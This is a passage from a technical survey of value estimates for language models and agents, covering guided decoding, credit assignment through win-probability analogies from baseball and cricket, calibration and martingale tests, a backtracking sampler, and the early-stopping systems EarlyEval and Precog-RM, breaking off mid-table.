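On MATH500, both adaptive versions beat the standard search or scored within 2.2 percentage points of it, using 33% to 99% of the computation. R1-Llama-8B's score rose from 70.2% to 83.2% with one version and 85.4% with the other, with less than half the computation. On AIME, Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell from 21.7% to 15.0% with the version that used fewer partial solutions, and to 18.3% with the one that used fewer continuations.

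Each result comes from a single run. Every search used the recalibrated PRM, so the experiment can't show how much recalibration contributed. The large gains may be due more to a weak standard search than to good budgeting. On AIME, R1-Qwen-7B scored 13.3% with the standard search, below the 14.1% it scored with a single attempt, so keeping the candidates the PRM rated highest seems to have discarded some good solutions.

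### Guidance changes the policy

Even if the language model stays the same, using value estimates to guide it changes the policy. Suppose prefix A has two equally likely next steps, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while both of prefix B's next steps have a success probability of 0.6. Without guidance, A's value is 0.5 and B's is 0.6. If a developer multiplies the chance of each next step by e^(2 × value), the model takes A's better step 83% of the time, which raises A's value to 0.77. B's value is still 0.6, so the estimates for the unguided model rank the two prefixes in the wrong order for the guided one.

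Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, try to close this gap by training on the guided model's answers. Their method, *iterative value refinement*, works as follows:

1. The unguided model writes four answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A value model learns to predict the final score from every prefix of those answers.
3. The value model guides the language model as it writes new answers.
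4. The value model trains again on the new answers and their scores, and the cycle can repeat.

The values here are expected scores from a reward model, not probabilities. In a dialogue task, answers from a guided search had an average reward of 2.82 after one round of training, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. The gain in summarization was much smaller, from 4.25 to 4.3.

The second round adds training data and changes their source, so either could explain the dialogue gain. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a second round of unguided answers. But raising the number of unguided answers from four to five per prompt helped only slightly, so more data alone probably isn't the main reason. The values from each round apply to the policy that wrote the training answers, and guiding with those values changes the policy again. The small gain in the third round suggests that the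 guided policy had nearly stopped changing.

The same paper also has evidence that values can be useful for a policy they don't describe. Liu and colleagues trained a value model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to guide two others:

| Llama model | Average reward, unguided | Average reward, guided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −7.71 | 3.78 |
| 3 billion parameters | 1.56 | 13.34 |
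| 8 billion parameters | 7.67 | 20.42 |

All three improved by 11 to 13 points. Another test measured resistance to harmful requests. When guided by a value model trained on an uncensored model's answers, the safety-trained model gave 97.5% safe responses, compared with 96.1% when the value model was trained on the safety-trained model's own answers. The test had only 200 prompts, so the difference is about three responses.

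These searches need only a ranking of partial answers, and a good ranking for one model is often good for another, but the values don't transfer between models. Before a model has written anything, the correct value is its average reward on that prompt. An accurate value for the unguided 3-billion-parameter model would therefore be about nine points too high for the smaller model, on average, and six too low for the larger one. It would also be about 12 points too low for the same model under guidance. A developer who needs accurate values for a guided model has to run the rollouts with guidance on, and rerun them after changing the guidance strength or the search width.

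## Can changes in the estimate measure what each step contributed?

*Win probability added* is the change in a team's win probability across one play. Analysts credit this change to the players involved. Baumer and colleagues trace the idea to Mills and Mills, who in 1970 added up the changes credited to each baseball player, counting those that helped his team as win points and those that hurt it as loss points. A player's rating was his win points divided by the sum of his win and loss points.

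Let V₀ be the estimate at the start, V₁, V₂ and so on the estimates after each play, and Y the outcome, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Over n plays, the changes add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Y − Vₙ₋₁) = Y − V₀

because every estimate after V₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The table shows this for the half-inning in which the Boston Red Sox lost to the Tampa Bay Rays, using the probabilities that Keyes calculated from scoring rates.

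| Play | Boston's chance before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikeout | 78.2% | 87.1% | +8.9 |
| Strikeout | 87.1% | 94.9% | +7.8 |
| Balk | 94.9% | 94.8% | −0.1 |
| Error, runner scores | 94.8% | 90.0% | −4.8 |
| Stolen base | 90.0% | 85.4% | −4.6 |
| Home run | 85.4% | 0% | −85.4 |
| Total | | | −78.2 |

The total would be the same whatever the estimates in between were. If the 94.8% estimate were 50% instead, the balk would lower Boston's estimate by 44.9 points and the error would raise it by 40, but the changes would still add up to −78.2. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the credit for any one play is right.

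The credit also depends on which moments the analyst records. An accurate throw by Boston's second baseman would have ended the game, so his error lowered Boston's chance of winning by about 10 points. The recorded drop was only 4.8 points because the earlier estimate of 94.8% already included the chance that the batter would reach base. If the analyst added an estimate just before the throw, the pitcher would get about +5 for a ball that should have been an out, and the fielder would get −10.

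### Leverage and fair credit

*Leverage* measures how much a play could change the win probability. It is the average absolute change over the play's possible outcomes, divided by the average for all plays.

Boston's chance of winning was 85.4% after the stolen base, with Kevin Kiermaier still at bat for the Rays. An out, which average batters make 69.4% of the time, would have raised it to 100%. A single (13.5% of the time) would have lowered it to 43.6%, and a home run (2.4%) to zero. The average possible change, weighted by likelihood, is about 20 percentage points, compared with about 3.46 for an ordinary play. Keyes divides the first figure by the second to get a leverage of 5.85.

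With their signs, the same changes average only +0.04 points. Fair credit requires this average to be zero before every play:

E[next estimate − current estimate | what is known before the play] = 0

This is the martingale property again. If the average were +2 points, Boston's pitcher would gain 2 points from each such batter without pitching any better than average.

In reinforcement learning, an action's contribution is measured by its *advantage*, which is the success probability after taking it minus the average success probability over all the actions the policy might have taken. When a language model writes text, only its own step changes the prefix, so the step's advantage is the value of the longer prefix minus the value of the shorter one. For an agent, the change in value also includes luck. For example, a sensible search may find nothing because a website is down.

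*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) uses changes in the estimate to give a tool-using model separate credit for a search, for what it extracts from the results and for its final answer. As in baseball, the credits add up to the outcome minus the starting estimate.

Even with perfect estimates, measuring changes in them is only one way to divide credit. In TangoTiger's *Game State Matrix* (2003), a triple in a tied last half-inning raises the home team's chance of winning from 65% to 95%, and the hit that brings the runner home adds only 5 points. The batter who hit the triple gets most of the credit because average teammates would usually have brought him home. In the discussion below the post, David Smyth objected that the changes credited to a relief pitcher are large partly because others put him into a close game.

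In basketball, ten players share every change in win probability, so Deshpande and Jensen use regression on the changes over each shift to estimate how much each player contributed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, also covers methods that compare the outcome with what would have happened if a default action had replaced the real one. Shapley values extend this by averaging a participant's contribution over different combinations of the others. These methods need either extra runs or a model of what would have happened.

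### A cricket model with exact credit

*The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, July 2026) tests whether one model can provide both fair credit and calibrated forecasts. It studies Twenty20 cricket, in which each team bats once for up to 120 balls. The team batting second must reach a known target before it runs out of balls or loses ten wickets (one for each batter who is out). The data cover 1,162 of these run chases (130,029 balls) from the Indian Premier League between 2008 and 2026.

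Mishra describes a chase by the balls left, the wickets left and the runs needed. The model estimates the probability of each outcome of the next ball (zero to six runs, or a wicket), then calculates win probabilities backward from the end of the chase. Each forecast is the average of the possible next forecasts, so the forecasts form an exact martingale by construction. Mishra never fits the win probabilities to match results.

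The leverage figures look sensible. A ball in the final over (six balls from one bowler) has 2.67 times the average leverage, and the batters with the highest leverage are well-known specialists in finishing a chase. But the forecasts are too extreme. The table groups chases by the runs needed per over.

| Runs needed per over | Average forecast | Actually won |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
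| 6–8 | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| 8–10 | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| 10–12 | 18.3% | 29.4% |
| 12–14 | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| 14–16 | 4.7% | 10.0% |

These forecasts are for the 998 chases up to 2023 that Mishra also used to build the model, so the recent rise in scoring can't explain the errors. The pattern was similar in the 2024–2026 seasons, but the gaps were larger. In those seasons, a logistic regression that used only the runs needed per over had a Brier score of 0.140, better than the exact model's 0.149.

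Mishra looked for the cause by elimination and checked whether the model had the wrong probabilities for single balls. Within each band of required runs, the predicted results closely matched the real ones. At most 1.8% of balls would have needed a different result for a perfect match, and less than 0.1% in the four bands with the most balls.

The remaining assumption was that the next ball depends only on the current state. To test it, Mishra subtracted the average runs for the stage of the innings and the wickets left, and found a correlation of 0.044 between neighboring balls. Mishra then shuffled the balls within each innings, which removes the effect of order but keeps influences on the whole innings, such as an easy pitch. The correlation fell to 0.008, so shared conditions explain about 18% of the original correlation. The remaining correlation was 0.036 for neighboring balls, 0.021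 for balls three apart and 0.008 for balls five apart.

Scoring therefore comes in short fast and slow spells, so teams win hard chases and lose easy ones more often than the model predicts. Wickets, by contrast, were slightly less likely just after another wicket.

Mishra then simulated the rest of each chase by drawing blocks of consecutive balls from real chases in similar situations. The average gap between forecast and win rate was 6.1 percentage points when balls were drawn singly and 4.5 when they were drawn in blocks of 20, so keeping short sequences together closed 26% of the gap. Mishra regards this as a minimum, because every new block interrupts a sequence.

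The miscalibration also biased the credit. The batters' changes should have added up to about zero over all chases, but they added up to +62.3 wins. By the summing identity, this total equals the number of wins minus the sum of the starting forecasts, so the starting forecasts were 5.4 points too low on average. As a result, batters received about 0.05 points too much credit per ball, and bowlers received that much too little.

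Mishra corrected this by subtracting the average change for balls with a similar win probability. Virat Kohli's total as a batter fell from 3.83 wins to 2.25, and the bowler Ravichandran Ashwin's rose from 4.21 to 5.55. But the corrected credits in a chase no longer add up to the outcome minus the starting forecast.

Mishra concludes that a single estimate over this state cannot provide both calibrated probabilities and exact credit, and recommends a separate model for each. Mishra presents this as an empirical result for one sport and one kind of model, not as a theorem.

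### Are short runs of scoring the whole cause?

Dependence between balls can't explain why the forecasts were too low on average. If the single-ball probabilities were right in every state, applying them to the real mix of states at any point would give the correct mix after one ball, after two, and so on to the end. The predicted share of wins would then match the real share, even if scoring came in streaks. Dependence could make some forecasts too high and others too low, but these errors would cancel out.

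They do not cancel out. Over all balls in the earlier seasons, the average forecast was 48.2%, but the batting team won 52.2% of the time. That 4-point difference accounts for most of the average gap across the bands, which is about 5.8 points. Some single-ball probabilities must therefore be wrong in ways that Mishra's check missed. The check compared averages within bands, and a band combines chases with 100 balls left and chases with ten. Wides and no-balls are one possible source of error, because they add runs without using up one of the 120 balls, while every outcome in the model uses one up.

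The simulation is inconclusive because a block of real balls also reflects the situation it came from. Some of the 26% may come from correcting the single-ball probabilities.

Even the short runs of scoring may have a simpler explanation than momentum. The same bowler delivers all six balls of an over. If balls in the same over share some influence and balls in different overs do not, the correlation should be proportional to the fraction of pairs that fall in the same over. That fraction is 5/6 for neighboring balls, 3/6 for balls three apart and 1/6 for balls five apart. The measured correlation for neighboring balls is 0.036, so it should be 0.022 for balls three apart and 0.007 for balls five apart. Mishra found 0.021 and 0.008.

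Three numbers are a loose test, but Mishra's shuffles can't rule out the bowler as the missing factor, because they controlled only for the innings and the batting partnership. Mishra found that adding how long the batter had been in did not improve the forecasts, and suggests that the missing factor may be impossible to observe in advance. But everyone knows who is bowling before the ball is delivered, so if the missing factor is the bowler, a model could include it, and the conflict between calibration and credit might shrink.

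### Incomplete and complete histories

The conflict occurs whenever a state leaves out something that affects the result. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent starts with a 60% chance of fixing a bug. In half its runs, the first step finds the cause and raises the chance to 90%, and in the other half it doesn't and the chance falls to 30%. The next step is routine and doesn't change the chance. By then the first step is no longer in the value model's context, though the agent can still see it.

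Averaging past outcomes gives estimates of 90% or 30% after the first step and 60% after the routine step. Working backward from the end gives 60% throughout, because every run passes through the same state, where the estimate is 60%. The table shows the credit, in points, for a run that finds the cause and succeeds.

| Estimate | Finding the cause | Routine step | Finishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
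| True probability | +30 | 0 | +10 | +40 |
| Average of past outcomes | +30 | −30 | +40 | +40 |
| Backward calculation | 0 | 0 | +40 | +40 |

The averaged estimates are calibrated at every step, but they penalize a harmless step after a good start and reward it after a bad one. The backward calculation gives an exact martingale, which avoids those predictable changes but can still assign the wrong credit. Here it gives no credit for finding the cause, and its 60% estimate is too low for the runs that found it, 90% of which succeed.

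Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*. The two methods agree when the state is complete and almost always disagree in a broad class of problems where it is incomplete. The researchers also trained agents to remember whatever reduced the disagreement, which improved performance in four games with hidden information, including Battleship.

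Basketball analysts had described much the same conflict in 2014. In *A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes*, Cervone, D'Amour and colleagues use player positions recorded 25 times a second to estimate how many points a possession will bring. They rejected direct regression because its estimates might change for reasons unrelated to what the players did. A Markov chain avoids this but needs a much cruder description of the court. They therefore use the detailed positions up to the next pass, shot or turnover and a crude chain after that. This approach still assumes that earlier details stop mattering once a pass arrives.

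An estimate that uses the complete history can be both calibrated and a martingale, because the true success probability given that history is both. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this probability also has the best possible expected Brier score at every step.

In tests on robots carrying out spoken-style instructions, such as moving an object, training each forecast toward the next one gave better Brier scores than training only on final results. This held for every combination of robot model and benchmark. Consistency between forecasts therefore improved accuracy here, unlike in Mishra's cricket model, where gaining consistency meant losing accuracy.

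### Value models that read the whole prefix

A language model's next words depend only on the text it can see, so a value model that reads the same text has a complete state, at least when no outside environment is involved. Mishra's conflict then need not arise, but a value model may fail to use all the information in that text.

A limited model behaves much like one with an incomplete state, because it treats some different prefixes as the same. According to *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019), if the model can't represent the true values, both averaging outcomes and bootstrapping stay biased even with unlimited data.

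Such a model can still have a weaker form of fairness. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) calls it Bellman calibration. When the only reward comes at the end, it means that the estimates one step after each prefix average to the rating those prefixes shared, so prefixes rated 60% are followed by estimates that average 60%. Developers can achieve this approximately by adjusting a finished model's scores. But if the model gives 60% both to runs that found the bug and to runs that did not, no adjustment to the score can separate them.

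The best direct evidence on language models comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*. They examined value models that read the whole prefix and train alongside a model solving mathematics problems. At each of nine points in an answer, they ran 128 continuations to measure the real chance of success. Between neighboring points, the value model's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured chance 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than a coin flip.

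One answer falsely claimed that an equation had only one solution. That claim lowered the real chance of success by 99 points, but the estimate rose by 4 points. Measurement noise does not explain the overall result. In a separate test with a fixed policy, a standard value model was right 50.5% of the time, and still only 51.2% of the time when the researchers counted only the changes that stood out from the noise.

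A value model can fail this test and still give useful forecasts. If its estimates distinguish easy problems from hard ones but barely change with individual steps, they may still be well calibrated and have a good AUROC. Hathidara found a similar weakness in agents' confidence, which mostly reflected the task.

Wang and colleagues' remedy uses Bayes' rule. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and each step multiplies them by

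P(step | the answer succeeds) / P(step | the answer fails)

If a step appears in 20% of the continuations that succeed and 5% of those that fail, it multiplies the odds of success by four, which raises a 50% chance to 80%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the value model produces one number per token and adds these up to get the log-odds. With the fixed policy, this design raised directional accuracy from 50.7% to 52.7%, a real improvement but still far too low to trust the credit for a single step.

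Longer steps may be easier to judge. Kumar and colleagues estimate values only where a tool call or its processing ends. Their estimate rose after 79.4% of successful extractions from search results and fell in 72.1% of cases where the model lost an answer that the search had found. These events are clear-cut, and Kumar and colleagues did not check the changes against rollouts, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues'. The set-up removes the raw search results once the model has summarized them. If the summary contains a plausible mistake, the value model may no longer be able to detect it, and the penalty then falls on the final answer.

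Too little data adds random error to each estimate. If the estimate for one prefix is 10 points too high, the step before it gets 10 points too many and the step after it gets 10 too few. These errors cancel when the changes are added up over several steps, because the total change depends only on the first and last estimates.

The same errors complicate tests of fairness. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) fits a line that predicts the change in a belief from its current level. For a martingale, the slope should be zero. The slopes were mostly positive for beliefs that language models expressed while reasoning about forecasts, opinions and paper reviews, so the models tended to reinforce their starting views. Random error makes estimates drift back, which lowers the slope, so a slope near zero could result from two faults that cancel out. To address this, the test in *LLM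 sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the belief from one step earlier.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that VinePPO avoids the limits of a value model by using rollouts from each prefix. However, rollouts are noisy. With N rollouts from the prefix before a step and N from the prefix after it, the change in an estimate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5/N). This is 25 percentage points with eight rollouts from each prefix and about 6 with 128. Eight are usually enough to find a claim that ruins a proof, but reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 1,250 from each prefix.

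## What do wrong estimates do to decoding and early stopping?

A developer who compares several half-written answers and keeps the best one only needs the value estimates to rank them correctly. Halving or squaring every estimate leaves the same answer on top. Other uses are more sensitive to errors in the estimates. Suppose a language model is equally likely to take step A, which has a 60% chance of success, or step B, which has a 30% chance.

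| Estimates for A and B | Keep the better step | Sample in proportion to the estimates | Drop steps rated below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.60 and 0.30 | A | A 67% of the time | Neither |
| Halved: 0.30 and 0.15 | A | A 67% of the time | B |
| Exaggerated: 0.90 and 0.10 | A | A 90% of the time | B |

Sampling depends on the ratio between the estimates, which is 2:1 in the first two rows and 9:1 in the third. Cutoffs and decisions about how many attempts to run depend on the size of the estimates.

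A distortion preserves the ranking of candidates only if it affects them all in the same way. Random error can change the ranking, and so can using a reward model trained on full answers to score prefixes.

Even exact values can steer beam search away from the best answer when answers can earn partial rewards. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct such a case in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. With 20-token answers, one opening leads to a perfect answer, with a reward of 1, once in 1,024 attempts and otherwise earns nothing. The other always earns 1/512. The second opening has twice the expected reward, so beam search keeps it and discards the only route to a perfect answer, unless the beam is more than 512 answers wide. Sampling in proportion to the same values finds a perfect answer a third of the time. This problem can't occur when answers only succeed or fail, because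 the best next step is always at least as good as the average one, so choosing the step with the highest exact value each time ends in success.

### Sampling in proportion to value

Suppose a developer wants correct answers in the same mix that the model would produce if it kept trying and threw away its failures. Bayes' rule gives the chance of each next token among the answers that succeed:

P(token | prefix, success) = P(token | prefix) × V(longer prefix) / V(prefix)

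V(prefix) is the same for every candidate token, so a program can multiply each token's probability by the value of the longer prefix and rescale the results to add up to 1. Over a whole answer, the values in between cancel, because each appears once above the line and once below. That leaves

P(answer) × V(finished answer) / V(start)

A finished answer has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With exact values, the sampler never produces a wrong answer, and correct answers appear in the same proportions relative to each other as in the model's ordinary output. If the model normally succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, one guided attempt replaces about 1,000 full attempts. The same derivation works for graded rewards if V is the expected value of e^(β × final score).

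With the exaggerated estimates in the table, 90% of the decoded answers pass through A, though only 67% of the model's correct answers do. The decoded answers may all still be correct if later estimates steer decoding away from the failures.

### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues show how far such a mix can drift even when each error is small. In their example, the model writes the tokens a, b and c with equal probability, and an answer is correct if it contains no c. The sampler should therefore choose a and b half the time each. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest token is an a, the sampler instead chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, at every step.

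| Answer length | Average number of a's, exact values | With the error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 |

It would be hard to tell which sampler wrote a single 100-token answer. At 10,000 tokens, about 99% of the faulty sampler's answers contain more than 5,119 a's, compared with 1% of the answers sampled using exact values. In general, an error of ε starts to be noticeable at a length of around 1/ε² tokens, which is about 10,000 tokens for an error of 1%.

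None of these answers contains a c, so a developer who needs one correct answer is unaffected. But the answers are less varied, which matters to someone generating test inputs or training data, for instance.

Estimates that arrive late do more harm. In another of the researchers' examples, the tokens are 0 and 1, and each 1 makes an answer e (about 2.7) times more desirable. The correct sampler writes a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. If the rating of each prefix reflects every token except the latest, no rating is wrong by more than a factor of two, but both candidate tokens always get the same rating, so the sampler writes 1s only half the time. The rating reflects the choice one token later, but a sampler that only moves forward can't go back and change it.

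The paper also includes a task that trained value models learned late. The model writes blocks of four bits. The first three are random, and the fourth is 0 if they contain an even number of 1s. An answer succeeds if every block ends in 0. A network easily learns to check the fourth bit but takes much longer to learn whether the first three contain an even number of 1s. Until then, a sampler gets each block right half the time, and all eight blocks of a 32-bit answer about once in 256 attempts.

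### When errors do not grow

Rohatgi and colleagues point out that errors don't build up if the estimates are the exact values for some other target, such as a slightly different checker. The estimates between the start and end of an answer then cancel as before, so the answer's probability depends only on the first and last ones. If both are within 10% of the truth, the probability is wrong by a factor of at most 1.1² = 1.21, however long the answer is. By contrast, in the example with a, b and c, a 100-token answer made entirely of a's is 105 times too likely.

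Estimates are exact for some target when each one equals the average of the possible next estimates under the unguided model. This is the martingale property. The faulty estimates violate it predictably, falling by 4.5% on average after an "a" and rising by 5% after a "b". A developer can look for such errors by comparing each estimate with the average estimate one step later.

Estimates can pass that test and still be poor, as Mishra's cricket forecasts showed. A value model that gives every prefix the same rating also passes, but sampling with it is the same as sampling from the unguided model.

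Training a value model by ordinary regression does not guarantee that it will pass the test. Some other designs pass automatically, such as rating a prefix by dividing the probability that a second language model gives it by the probability from the first. The researchers suggest that this may be why such implicit value functions have guided text generation better in earlier work.

### Letting the sampler go back

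In one test, a small language model had to write a sentence without the letter *e*. The usual method blocks any token that contains the letter, and under it the model wrote a sentence about buying two "hamburgars". It had already written the start of the word when the rule blocked the normal ending.

Their algorithm, VGB, can remove tokens as well as add them. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer.
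2. Rate the current prefix and every prefix that is one token longer.
3. Give the option of removing the last token a weight equal to the current prefix's rating. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its probability times the rating of the longer prefix.
4. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of moves. If the result is a finished answer, return it, and otherwise start again.

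(The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

If the current prefix is rated 0.8 but the possible next prefixes average only 0.2, VGB removes the last token with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the two values were swapped, the probability would be 20%, and if they were equal, it would be 50%. VGB therefore backtracks most often where the estimates violate the martingale property by falling, on average, from one prefix to the next.

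Wrong ratings for unfinished prefixes change how long the random walk takes to settle, but not the final mix of answers. Each prefix is connected to the prefixes one token longer, and the rule in step 3 gives each connection a weight of P(longer prefix) × the longer prefix's rating, the same in both directions. In a random walk of this kind, the share of time spent at each point is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A finished answer has only one connection, so its share is proportional to P(answer) × its own rating. If a checker supplies that rating, finished answers appear in exactly the right proportions.

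The main theorem gives an upper limit on that time. It assumes that the ratings of finished answers are exact and that every other rating is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For answers of length H, the number of moves then grows roughly as H² × (1 + ε)⁴. A run can stop on an unfinished answer, and repeating it until it stops on a finished one raises the total to about H³, though according to the paper a known adjustment brings this back to H².

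A running time that grows with H² is much better than one that doubles with every token, but it is still long. For a 10,000-token answer, H² is 100 million. Good estimates don't avoid this, because even with perfect estimates the walk moves forward and back equally often and so makes slow progress. Adding and removing whole blocks of text would reduce H.

Keeping estimates within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value is also demanding, especially when that value is small. A rating of 5% for a prefix that succeeds 15% of the time is wrong by a factor of three, while a rating of 85% for one that succeeds 95% of the time is wrong by a factor of only 1.12. Both count as 10-point errors in the expected calibration error (ECE).

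Rohatgi and colleagues give an extreme case where only one sequence of random bits is correct. If the sequence has 40 bits, a prefix with the first 20 correct still has only about a one in a million chance of success. A value model that assigns zero to every prefix of up to 20 bits is therefore almost perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is very close to zero. But it gives no guidance until the first 21 bits are correct, which takes about two million attempts by random guessing.

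A further theorem requires the ratings to be accurate only on average over the answers a developer wants. However, value models mostly train on the answers a model usually writes, and the researchers show that accuracy on those isn't enough. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker. For 32-token answers and ε = 0.1, it ensures only that 90% of the desired answers, weighted by how often they should appear, are at most about 18,600 times too rare.

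### Tests on brackets and Python

The experiment used a small language model trained on strings of correctly nested brackets, 80% square and 20% round. When given an unusual opening of 16 round brackets, the model completed it correctly only 2.8% of the time. A value model was trained on 10,000 of its completions. Each method generated 3,000 completions without access to a checker.

| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
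|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Sampling by value, forward only | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 candidates at each token | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always keeping the top-rated candidate produced mostly correct completions but little variety, and with 32 candidates the model wrote the same correct string every time. VGB was nearly as accurate without losing variety. Its momentum version makes the walk less likely to change direction, so it wanders less.

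For a similar opening, the forward-only sampler most often made its mistakes at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens, and the value estimates dropped soon afterward. A sampler that backtracks can use these late drops to go back and undo the mistake.

However, VGB took 23 times as many steps as forward-only sampling. Anyone with a bracket checker could instead use those steps to run the forward-only sampler up to 23 times, and would almost certainly get a correct completion. So the case for VGB is strongest when there is no checker or when the mix of answers matters.

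The researchers tested the mix on 12 openings, this time with a checker for finished strings. They compared the positions of the opening brackets with those in the model's own correct completions. The average error was 0.39 for forward-only sampling and 0.25 for VGB, and VGB did better on all 12 openings. The momentum version did no better than forward-only sampling. Rerunning the unguided model until it succeeds gives exactly the correct mix, but took 604 steps on average. VGB took 416, about a third fewer, but still had a noticeable error. This error doesn't contradict the theorem, because in the experiments VGB stopped at the first finished answer instead of running for a fixed number of moves.

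In one experiment, a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for a short Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 24% lower than the forward-only sampler's, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of data they used and the share of distinct tests. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the value model used the language model's internal state at the last token alone instead of an average over all the tokens written so far.

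### When stopping a run is a mistake

Early stopping compares an estimate with a cutoff, so an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose a fresh agent run costs $3 and succeeds 30% of the time, so a success costs $10 on average. If finishing a half-completed run costs another $1, it is worth finishing when its chance of success is above 10%, because a success then costs less than $10 on average.

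Now take 1,000 half-completed runs that a value model rates at 5%, when in fact 15% of them would succeed.

| | If 5% were right | At the true 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finishing all 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Successes | 50 | 150 |
| Cost of the same successes from fresh runs | $500 | $1,500 |
| Effect of stopping | Saves $500 | Wastes $500 |

If the true rate were 8%, stopping would still be right, so the error would do no harm. The value model might also rank the runs perfectly, in which case AUROC would not reveal the problem. A developer who knows the true rate can correct it by moving the cutoff.

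Checking repeatedly creates another problem, because one unlucky estimate can end a run. Suppose a run has a steady 30% chance of success, and the rule is to stop it if eight rollouts all fail. This happens 5.8% of the time at any one check. Over ten checks, the rule would stop 45% of such runs, even though every estimate is unbiased. Requiring eight more failures before stopping would lower this to about 3%.

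### EarlyEval

Testing an agent on a benchmark is expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, costs $715 to $935 for three leading models. The paper's system stops a run once its result looks clear and records the predicted result in place of the real one.

After every step, EarlyEval computes several hundred features of the run so far. They include counts of edits, tests and errors, how long ago each last happened, and a numerical summary of the text. Where the benchmark has a reference solution, they also include how much the agent's work overlaps with it. One set of decision trees then predicts success, and another predicts failure. The trees train on inherited labels from other agents' runs on the same benchmark, and a logistic curve fitted to separate runs converts their scores into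 probabilities.

The researchers tested EarlyEval on each agent after training it on all the others. The table covers 16 language models on SWE-bench Verified and includes only runs that EarlyEval stopped as failures.

| Cutoff for predicted failure | Runs stopped, per 1,000 | Of these, would have succeeded | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 289 | 36 | 30.3% |
| 85% | 242 | 22 | 25.5% |
| 90% | 205 | 13 | 21.6% |
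| 95% | 144 | 5 | 15.4% |
| 97% | 104 | 2 | 11.6% |

At the 95% cutoff, EarlyEval also stopped 204 runs per 1,000 as successes, though about 12 of them would have failed. The two kinds of stopping together saved 26% of all steps. The mistakes partly cancelled out, so the average score was only 0.8 percentage points too high and the ranking of the 16 models hardly changed (correlation of 0.991).

Wrongly stopping a run matters less here than in most uses of early stopping, because a benchmark needs only the average. A customer whose run was one of the five wrongly stopped would get nothing. Stopping a run because it is predicted to succeed wouldn't help a customer either, since the work would be unfinished. Shi and colleagues recommend using EarlyEval to compare versions during development, and full runs to produce official scores.

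The failure predictions were right more often than the cutoff required at every setting. The success predictions were too at cutoffs up to 90%, but at cutoffs of 95% and 97% they were right only 93.9% and 93.5% of the time. The weighting used in training may contribute to this shortfall. Each prefix of a run with T steps has a weight of 1/(T + 1), so that long runs don't dominate. But failed runs tend to be longer, so each of their prefixes gets less weight, and the model can overestimate the chance of success. For example, if 10% of a group of similar prefixes come from successful runs of 50 steps and the rest come from failed runs of 100 steps, the model learns the weighted success rate of 18%.

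The reference solutions mattered little to EarlyEval, which still saved 24.7% of steps without them. It saved only 16.4% without the counts and timings of the agent's actions.

The success predictions were much less reliable for an unfamiliar scaffold, the software that prompts a model and carries out its commands. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, success predictions at an 85% cutoff were right 81.8% of the time when the training data included the scaffold but not the model, and 69.0% of the time with an unseen scaffold. Failure predictions at the same cutoff remained accurate, at 91.8%. High accuracy on failures is easier to reach on benchmarks where most runs fail, so it may not mean the system is better at recognizing failing behavior.

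### Precog-RM

Precog-RM, the predictor that *Divergent Paths* introduced in October 2026, compares an unfinished run with finished attempts at the same task. A text encoder turns each action and each reply from the environment into a list of numbers, leaving out the agent's private reasoning. A small neural network then summarizes the whole run as a single point. Averaging the points of known successes gives one reference point, and averaging those of known failures gives another. The prediction depends on the distance to each:

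P(success) = e^(−distance to successes) / (e^(−distance to successes) + e^(−distance to failures))

A run at distance 1 from the successes and 3 from the failures has a predicted success probability of 88%. Training places the points so that these probabilities fit the known results.

The researchers stopped a run when the predicted probability of either success or failure passed a cutoff. They tested this on Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and on BFCLv3, which tests whether agents call software functions correctly.

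| Benchmark and cutoff | Runs stopped, per 1,000 | Wrong predictions | Accuracy when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench, 90% | 450 | 72 | 84% |
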